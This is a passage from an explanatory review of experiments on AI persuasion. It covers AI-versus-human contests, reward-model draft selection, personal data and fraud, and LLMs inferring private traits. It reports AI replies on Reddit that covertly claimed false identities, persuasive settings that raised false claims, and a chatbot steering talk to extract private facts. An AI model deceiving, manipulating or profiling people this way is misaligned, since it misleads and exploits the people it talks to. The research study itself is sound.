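Both calculations are legitimate, but 4.1 should be compared with 6.0, because each compares debaters with the AI in their own experiment. On that basis, coaching narrowed the gap by about 1.9 points. Subtracting 4.1 from 4.6 would wrongly suggest that coaching had almost no effect. The 1.9-point estimate is still uncertain because the researchers did not assign coaching at random. They compared 56 debaters in one experiment with 43 in a later one, so practice with the task or a change in who took part could also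 have contributed.

Coached debaters matched an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Coaching alone did not close the gap, and a company deploying a chatbot has no reason to limit it in this way.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The donation experiment gave the humans a task much closer to their job. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Each person the canvassers or Claude tried to persuade could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

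Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave 12.9 pence more on average. The people being persuaded also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers comes from these figures. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, is more reliable.

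The amounts were also tiny by the canvassers' usual standards. AppcoUK's earlier campaign raised an average of £36.50 per donor, and those donors gave their own money. In the experiment, the people being persuaded were deciding what to do with a pound the researchers had just given them.

### Campaign advertisements

A political campaign can also buy advertising to change opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with short campaign videos. The study tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with a total of 19,145 people.

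One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that US state colleges charge local residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3.

The evidence on the other issue, a higher minimum wage, is weaker. The video failed to display, so the researchers used a result from one of their earlier studies, in which an advertisement had raised opposition by 9.7 points. They reweighted that result to match the new participants, which reduced it to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so the reweighting nearly doubled their lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7. The second experiment had no human condition, so the direct evidence that chatbots outperform advertisements comes from one issue.

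The conditions also favoured the chatbot. In a typical conversation it wrote 614 words over seven turns and could respond to each objection, whereas the video lasted less than a minute. The control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, so the experiment lacked an active control. In practice, a campaign needs to know how many people each method would persuade for the same money. An advertisement that persuades a smaller share of its viewers may still change more minds if it reaches many more people.

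Even so, the result suggests that models have improved. The earlier study, which used a similar set-up and an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Its two experiments supplied nearly half the participants in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, so part of the evidence behind that average of zero is already out of date.

### Which chatbot, with which instructions

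The AI side of the comparison needs as much care as the human side. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average effects ranged from 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 11.8 for Grok 4. Each model received either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to persuade with information, and this changed the order:

| Model | Plain instruction (pp) | Information instruction (pp) |
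|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect with the plain instruction and the smallest with the information instruction. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so some of the closer rankings are meaningless. But GPT-5's drop fits an earlier result, in which the information instruction weakened GPT-4.1. Claude models ranked highest overall in both experiments.

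Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the strongest model in their contest. In the opinion experiments they told every model to persuade with information, the instruction that also suited Claude best here. A different instruction might have produced a different winner. A result for one model under one instruction is therefore a poor guide to what an operator could achieve after trying several models and instructions.

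### How far the lead extends

Every human persuader in the contest with experts was a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade. A doctor who knows a patient's history, or a friend who has earned trust over years, may persuade someone a stranger could not. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, which their experiments did not measure.

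The humans also had to type, which matters most for the canvassers, whose usual work depends on speaking to people and reading their reactions. The chat window blocked copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to prevent anyone from secretly using AI, but a sales agent can normally paste in prepared answers, and many could now ask a chatbot to draft them. The experiments therefore compare a chatbot with an unaided person, although in practice a company may be choosing between a chatbot and a person who uses one.

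The persuadees were paid about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to stay to the end and kept them reading messages that averaged nearly 300 words. This may have helped the AI more than the humans. The persuadees had also volunteered for research. The AI's lead held in their first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it does not depend on experienced participants or on one kind of person, but people who would never sign up for such a study might react differently to both kinds of persuader.

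The contest included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Any of these groups might do better than the canvassers, particularly when a decision involves large sums or a long relationship. Their absence leaves a gap in the evidence, but it does not justify assuming that they would win, since people have made similar predictions about debaters and fundraisers.

None of these objections overturns the result under the conditions tested. In typed conversations with strangers who had agreed to take part, leading models from 2025 and 2026 changed opinions on policy by roughly 4 to 8 points more on a 100-point scale than lay people, tournament winners, elite debaters or professional canvassers did. One of the models also raised more in donations from a £1 bonus than canvassers with fundraising experience did. An assessor can rely on these findings when judging a chatbot that messages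 strangers about politics or small donations, but not to rank it above a trusted friend or a good salesperson talking face to face.

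## Finding out what makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot that outperforms professional canvassers differs from them in many ways. It writes faster, sends longer messages, and can supply facts on almost any subject. Comparing their results alone doesn't show which of these differences matters. To find out, researchers change one thing, keep the rest the same, and see whether the persuasive effect changes.

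Suppose a company's new model persuades better than its old one. The new model is larger, but the company has also changed its post-training, so either could be the reason. To test the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in size but have had identical post-training. They can test several causes in one experiment by randomly and independently choosing the model, the instructions and the training method for each conversation. Each set of instructions then gets a similar mix of models.

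In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues applied this approach to 19 models and 707 political issues in three UK experiments. They also checked 466,769 claims that the models made. The abstract of this "levers study" reports 76,977 participants, but that figure counts responses. The supplement lists 42,357 different people, many of whom took part in more than one experiment.

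The study first tested whether conversation adds anything to a written message. Some people read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, while others talked to the same model. Conversation moved opinion 2.94 points further with GPT-4o and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5, which Hackenburg and colleagues give as gains of 41% and 52%. For GPT-4.5, 3.60 is indeed 52% of the message's 6.9-point effect. For GPT-4o, 2.94 is 48% of the 6.1-point effect they report for the message, so the 41% probably comes from a slightly different comparison. The gain is large either way, but some of it may be due to length rather than the back-and-forth, because a conversation of seven turns, the average in these experiments, usually contains far more than 200 words.

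### Size, post-training and instructions

The levers study measured a model's size by the amount of computation its developer used to train it. Across all the models, each tenfold increase went with a gain of 1.59 points. The leading models of early 2025 averaged 10.6 points, which gives this forecast for larger ones:

predicted effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation ÷ computation of those models)

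Ten times the computation would raise the effect to about 12.2 points, and a hundred times to about 13.8.

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models the same post-training on ordinary conversations. Persuasion rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in size. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size may still matter for those models, but differences in their post-training could hide its effect.

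The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. That difference is larger than the gain forecast from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers could not see OpenAI's methods, so they could not tell which change had made the newer version more persuasive.

A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Each model received one of eight sets, including a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a gain of 27%. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. The experiment tested only how well language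 models carried out these techniques, so it doesn't show that they fail when people use them.

### How a reward model picks a reply

The largest gains in the levers study, up to 51%, came from post-training. The researchers tried two methods of training for persuasion. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies:

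1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation up to any given point. This copy is the reward model.
3. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies to the person's latest message.
4. The reward model scores each draft by how persuasive it is likely to be.
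5. The person receives only the draft with the highest score. The process repeats after their next message.

A simplified formula shows what this selection can achieve:

expected gain per reply = r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true persuasiveness, and r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true values. The last term, m, is how many standard deviations the best draft typically lies above the average. If the drafts follow a bell curve, m is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore raises the gain by only about 15%, whereas doubling s doubles it.

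Using a reward model to choose between drafts helped some models more than others. It added 2.32 points to the open models' average of 7.3, a gain of about 32%, but only 0.63 to the companies' own models, which started from 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because the companies' models produce more uniform drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose between.

Imitating persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Some of those conversations may have succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, leaving the model little to learn from them.

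Imitation did help in a smaller experiment. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, most of them written by one small Llama model at different stages of training. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained the model on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added only 0.03. Both stages used the same data, so the model may have had little left to learn in the second. The model was also unusual in having previously been trained on conspiracy websites. Texts by GPT-4 were no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the larger experiments. The researchers had not registered their plan in advance.

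Reward models could let an unknown developer with fewer resources than a large company build a small model that is as persuasive as a leading company's chatbot but lacks its safeguards. In the levers study, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies. But that reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with real people. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the later contest with expert humans, restricts access to the transcripts partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

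### Slowing the AI down

The contest with expert humans tested speed and length directly. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a slowed-down AI, which sent about 55 words after 92 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's limit every day:

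new limit = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length in words, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 57 over the first half of its planned conversations, its next limit would be (51 − 28.5) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words.

When the AI was slowed down, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations stayed about the same length (6.4 turns compared with 6.5), so length doesn't explain the drop.

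The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the conversation did. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI has an advantage because its throughput lets it fit more information into a conversation.

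The experiment changed speed and length together, so their effects cannot be separated. The AI and the debaters also still differed in how many claims they made. Coaching had raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies between four and five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, so each human claim may have been more persuasive on average.

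### What an R² of 0.89 shows

The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Groups with more claims per conversation had larger persuasive effects, with an R² of 0.89. This statistic measures how closely a set of points follows a fitted line:

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line ÷ squared distances from the overall average)

An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than the average. Here the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for 89% of the variation between the 13 group averages. It would account for much less of the variation between individuals. People differ in how easily they are persuaded, and averaging over hundreds of conversations in each group smooths out most of those differences.

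A high R² also doesn't show that claims cause persuasion, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. Groups that made more claims also tended to write more, and their arguments may have been better. When the researchers included the numbers of words and claims in the same calculation, the number of claims was the better predictor. The pattern also held among the human groups alone, although there were only four.

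In the levers study, the computer assigned instructions at random, and those that produced more claims generally made the chatbots more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. But both instructions and reward models change more than the number of claims. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained. It probably also selected better arguments, or ones that suited that moment in the conversation.

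The same rate overstates the effect of slowing the AI down. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points, but the reduction was 4.2 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that each further claim adds less than the one before.

Newer models may also make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used persuasion instructions from the levers study on 60 of that study's issues and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the levers study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the 0.70 figure is an average over many models and instructions.

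### Taking the facts away

A better test of cause is to remove the facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, then talked to an AI that argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the standard conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
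|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented to the person as a debate | 11.9 |
| Person warned that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The AI still told people that the theory was false, but without evidence this had about a third of the usual effect. The AI also used many more stories and examples in these conversations, so the experiment shows that facts and reasoning worked better than what the AI offered instead.

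The result for short replies is compatible with the result for the slowed-down AI. Halving the length of replies did not detectably reduce persuasion, but it cut the number of claims per conversation only from 26.2 to 17.7, whereas slowing the AI down cut it from 37 to 12. If the same proportional cut in claims reduces persuasion by as much as it did for the slowed-down AI, the expected loss from shorter replies is only about 1.5 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points, so it would probably have missed a loss that small.

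In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so conversation may help, but much of the effect doesn't depend on it. The interval for that estimate is 58% to 101%, which includes the roughly two-thirds found for messages in the levers study.

### More claims, and more false ones

If information persuades people, a persuasive chatbot could also leave them better informed, provided the information is true. In the levers study, an AI fact-checker with web access rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but that comparison covered only 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o.

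The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Imitating persuasive conversations, which hardly affected persuasion, raised accuracy by about 5 points.

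Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an operator who combined the most persuasive settings could achieve an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything they tested. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims, because there is little evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. But this was a weak test of what lying can do, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than conditions with the same total number of claims but fewer false ones.

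False claims seem to persuade no worse than true ones. In the contest with expert humans, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An assessor therefore can't rely on users' complaints to detect a chatbot that misinforms them. However, some models in the contest were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a persuasive chatbot need not be inaccurate.

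### Other explanations

If the number of claims does matter, it could be for several reasons. Each claim might add a little to the case. People might also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular person. If each claim had a 5% chance of being that one, a list of 12 would include it 46% of the time and a list of 37 would include it 85% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

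Long, fast messages may also give people less chance to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade sooner, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders' did.

People may also choose not to object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with an AI.

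This could account for part of the slowed-down AI's result. Nobody told the participants in that contest whether their partner was human, but 294 words arriving in under a second strongly suggests an AI. They rated the slower version as more human, by 7.5 points out of 100, so they may have argued back more. To separate this from the effect of the claims, researchers would have to independently vary the number of claims and what people believe about their partner.

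Trust also seems to strengthen the effect of the facts without being necessary for it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions after a short message told them it was biased against their side. In the conspiracy research, Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, but people with low trust still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than a control group.

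All of this evidence concerns beliefs and opinions. Facts about the issue were the weakest strategy for getting petition signatures, so the number of claims a chatbot makes is a poor predictor of whether it can get people to act. The AI that raised money for Save the Children relied on facts about donations, but people also rated it well above the canvassers for helping them plan how to give and for building up from small commitments. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

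## Testing whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

Personalisation means fitting a message to facts known or inferred about the person who receives it. It has added little persuasive effect in most experiments on political argument, although a chatbot that persuades by supplying facts might do better if it knew which facts matter to the reader. Advertisers and political campaigns have paid for personalisation for years, and a language model can do it for every customer or voter at little extra cost.

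To find out what personal data adds, researchers have the same model argue about the same topics, and decide at random whether it gets facts about the person:

gain from personalisation = persuasive effect with personal data − persuasive effect without it

Comparing a chatbot that has the data with a human who doesn't cannot answer the question, because the persuader and the data both change.

A chatbot given no personal data still learns about people from what they type, so the gain from personal data includes only what it adds to what the chatbot learns this way. If someone explains their doubts at length, the data adds less.

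### What the data is and how a chatbot uses it

The data can be demographic (such as age, education or party) or cover a person's stated views, personality or past conversations. A chatbot can use a woman's age and job to guess why she might oppose a new bus lane, but if she has explained her reasons, it can answer her actual objection.

An operator can put personal data in the model's instructions. A developer can also train the model on conversations that include such data, so that it learns to use the data. Or a reward model that receives the data can select from the chatbot's drafts.

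Using personal data to choose a message helps only if the best message differs from person to person. Suppose argument A moves young people by 10 points and older people by 6, while argument B moves them by 6 and 10. If the groups are the same size, either argument alone averages 8 points, and giving each group its better argument raises that to 10. But if A moves the two groups by 10 and 7 points and B moves them by 6 and 5, A is better for both, so tailoring the argument gains nothing even though the groups respond differently.

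Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should ask which method of personalisation works best and by how much, not whether personalisation works, because a personalised approach has every option a generic one has, and more. This is true of an ideal persuader, which would ignore useless data, but a real model may use the data badly, for instance by focusing on pensions with every pensioner, including those who care more about other issues. An experiment can therefore still find no gain from personalisation, or even a loss.

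### Psychological targeting before chatbots

Well before ChatGPT, researchers used computers to infer personal traits from Facebook likes and status updates, according to the literature reviewed in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made targeting based on such data notorious by collecting it from Facebook users for election campaigns. Salvi and colleagues note that most scholars think targeting works, but some dispute its basic assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message.

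Language models then made it possible to write a separate message for each person, with mixed results. Rogiers and colleagues describe an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to up to nine personal attributes. On average, these messages were no more effective than a well-written generic one. In another study that Rogiers and colleagues review, people found political advertisements slightly more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. This is weaker evidence, because people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds.

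Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*. All four changed attitudes, but tailored messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and describes the findings overall as conflicting.

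### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

To test personalisation in conversation, Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people, who reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each person then debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The computer assigned the topic and each person's side. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the person's six answers, and GPT-4 had instructions to use them astutely. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

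The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of people would otherwise have reached a given level of agreement, raising the odds by 81.2% would bring that share to about 44%, which is not the same as persuading 81.2% more people. Salvi and colleagues also calculate from this result that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

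The 81.2% figure compares a machine that has data with a human who has none. To isolate the data, GPT-4 has to be compared with itself:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.487, or odds about 49% higher with personal data

The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The correct value is P = 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now say this comparison cannot establish that personal data helped.

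After the correction, the best estimate is still a sizeable gain, but the evidence for it was always weak because each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. The intervals for the two versions also overlap widely, so the fact that GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had the data doesn't show that the data made the difference.

### Eleven small results

The levers study had far more conversations and tested all three ways of using the data. In its first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added each person's opening rating and written reasons for it to the model's instructions. For the later experiments, they also had each person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view and sense of the issue's importance. They trained some models on conversations, about half of which included this information, and built a reward model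 that could use it to choose replies.

| Use of personal data | Models | Gain (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions, ten issues | Open | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| In the instructions, ten issues | Companies' own | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| In the instructions, hundreds of issues | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Training on personal data | Open | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Reward model, second experiment | Open | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
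| Reward model, second experiment | Companies' own | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Reward model, third experiment | Companies' own | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |
| Training and reward model together | Open | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |

Three more estimates, for models without persuasion training in the second and third experiments, were 0.25, −0.20 and 0.77 points. The average of all eleven estimates, weighted by precision, is a gain of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). Without personal data the effect was 8.5 points, so the data made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. Telling a model to concentrate on facts added about five times as much as the personal data did.

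The open models gained most when a reward model chose their replies, but the intervals are too wide to show that one method is better than another. A larger gain from this method would make sense, since a reward model can use the data to choose between drafts that already differ.

### How both results can be right

A rough conversion puts the two studies on the same 100-point scale. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data beat humans without it by 0.36 points on a 1-to-5 scale, or 9 points out of 100. If odds convert to points at the same rate throughout, the data alone accounts for about 6 of those points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 12. The 0.43-point gain in the levers study falls within that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The study by Salvi and colleagues was too small to detect a gain of that size.

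The true gain may also have been larger in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for the long lists of facts that made later chatbots persuasive. Choosing the right point for the person may matter more when the chatbot can write so little. The computer also chose which side participants argued, so GPT-4 could learn less about their real beliefs from their arguments. In the levers study, people discussed their own opinions, so even a chatbot without personal data could learn a lot about them.

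The models in the levers study generally had more useful information than GPT-4 did, so the choice of data doesn't explain the smaller gain. But the studies used different models, and newer ones may write generic arguments that are harder to improve. Salvi and colleagues found little difference in measured language between GPT-4's debates with and without data, so their text analysis doesn't show how the data might have helped.

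### The covert test on r/ChangeMyView

The Zurich researchers who secretly posted AI replies on Reddit were also testing personalisation. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. The computer assigned each new post at random to a generic reply, a personalised reply, or a reply from a model trained on comments that had previously changed minds on the forum.
2. For personalised replies, a language model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
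3. The system wrote 16 candidate replies. Generic and personalised ones came from a mix of three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
4. An AI judge picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a delay.
5. The researchers counted how many replies earned a delta, the mark that authors give to a comment that changed their view.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, replies from the model trained on the forum's own comments 9.0%, and human commenters 2.7%. If the three AI groups were about the same size, the 1.2-point gain from personalisation has an interval from about −7 to +10 points. The test therefore can't distinguish between no gain and one that would raise the success rate by more than half. The generic version also had a lot of information about each poster's views, because people on this forum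 explain their opinion and reasons in the post.

Other problems make the result hard to rely on. The team replied to 1,061 posts but discarded the 55% that later disappeared, which left 478. By comparison, the levers study lost about 3%. The draft doesn't give the losses for each group or report how often the inferred traits were correct. The team took its findings offline, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, so no finished paper provides this information.

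The AI's false identities also make it harder to tell whether personal data made the replies more persuasive. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 42.9% of them. A commenter who claims to have been through the same thing as the reader may persuade for reasons unrelated to the argument. The released comments don't show which group they came from, so nobody outside the team can check whether the personalised replies included more of these claims.

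Jaidka and Ahmed also found references to identity in 46.1% of comments, but this figure doesn't measure how many used personal data. One of their examples is a comment that mentions teenagers in a discussion about teenagers.

The people on the forum never agreed to take part. The moderators, whose post appears in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), said they would have refused permission. They also said the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the team had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Swissinfo reports that the commission had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules.

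The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, told her followers it was "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team later apologised. The university said that the lead researcher had left before the test began and that the researchers were responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling. It was new to the people affected, who had written their posts over time for other readers, not for a program compiling a description of them.

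Linch argues that the deception makes the test more realistic, because people who misuse AI will lie too. This is a good reason to take the high success rate of the AI replies seriously. But the added realism doesn't help us work out what the personal data contributed, since the generic replies did almost as well.

### Chatbots that remember

A chatbot that someone uses every day could know much more about them than any of these experiments allowed. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for persuading the same user in conversations over several years. The system records past sessions, the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the user makes concessions. To show that such records make people easier to persuade, researchers would have to let the system use them with some users but not others, and compare how much the users' opinions or actions change.

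In *Tailored to you* (2026), Kirk and colleagues varied memory in this way, but to study people's wellbeing and their relationship with the chatbot. When the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, people were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, and more inclined to think of AI as conscious. These results don't show that memory makes a chatbot more persuasive, but people may question advice less when it comes from a friend. A study of a single political conversation can't measure that kind of influence.

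### Why fraud and abuse may be different

The best estimate for political argument is that personal data adds about half a point to a persuasive effect of 8 or 9 points. That estimate comes from British adults discussing policy, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that most persuasion research focuses just as narrowly on public policy and Western participants.

A gain this small could still matter a lot in fraud. Suppose one person in a thousand sends money after receiving a generic scam message, and three in a thousand do after receiving a personalised one. Personalisation would then triple the number of victims, even though the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, less than half the gain in the levers study.

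Personal data also makes fraud more believable. A fake bank message is more convincing if it names the recipient's bank, whereas a good argument for a bus lane works on many people without such details. Some threats are impossible without personal data. The charity's chatbot could threaten to tell the woman's employer about her debts only because it knew about them.

Criminals can also use personal data to decide whom to approach. The experiments assigned people to conversations at random, so they don't measure what a persuader might gain by choosing easier targets.

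## Testing whether a chatbot can find a person's weak points

In most experiments on personalised argument, the researchers gave the chatbot facts about each person. Someone choosing a victim has to find such facts first, then work out which people are easy to exploit.

Suppose the bereaved woman from the charity example also posts on a forum under a made-up name. A model might infer from a remark about cooking for one that she lives alone. It might then link the account to her real name and collect information about her from public web pages. Finally, it might detect that this month she would trust almost anyone who was kind to her. Researchers test these abilities separately, and a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

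### Inferring what someone has not said

Attribute inference means working out a private fact about a person, such as their age or income, from text that may not state it. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first comprehensive test of this ability in large language models. They read 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled up to eight attributes for each person, which took about 112 hours. They then had nine models guess the same attributes from the comments alone.

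The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for this traffic manoeuvre.

The researchers used their own labels as the correct answers and scored GPT-4 only on the labels they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers in those cases. It doesn't show how well the model does with people who reveal less about themselves.

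Deleting the obvious clues gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool had removed places, dates, names and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from 86% to about 55%. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steered the conversation to learn where users lived and their age and sex. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time, although the simulated users had been told not to reveal these facts.

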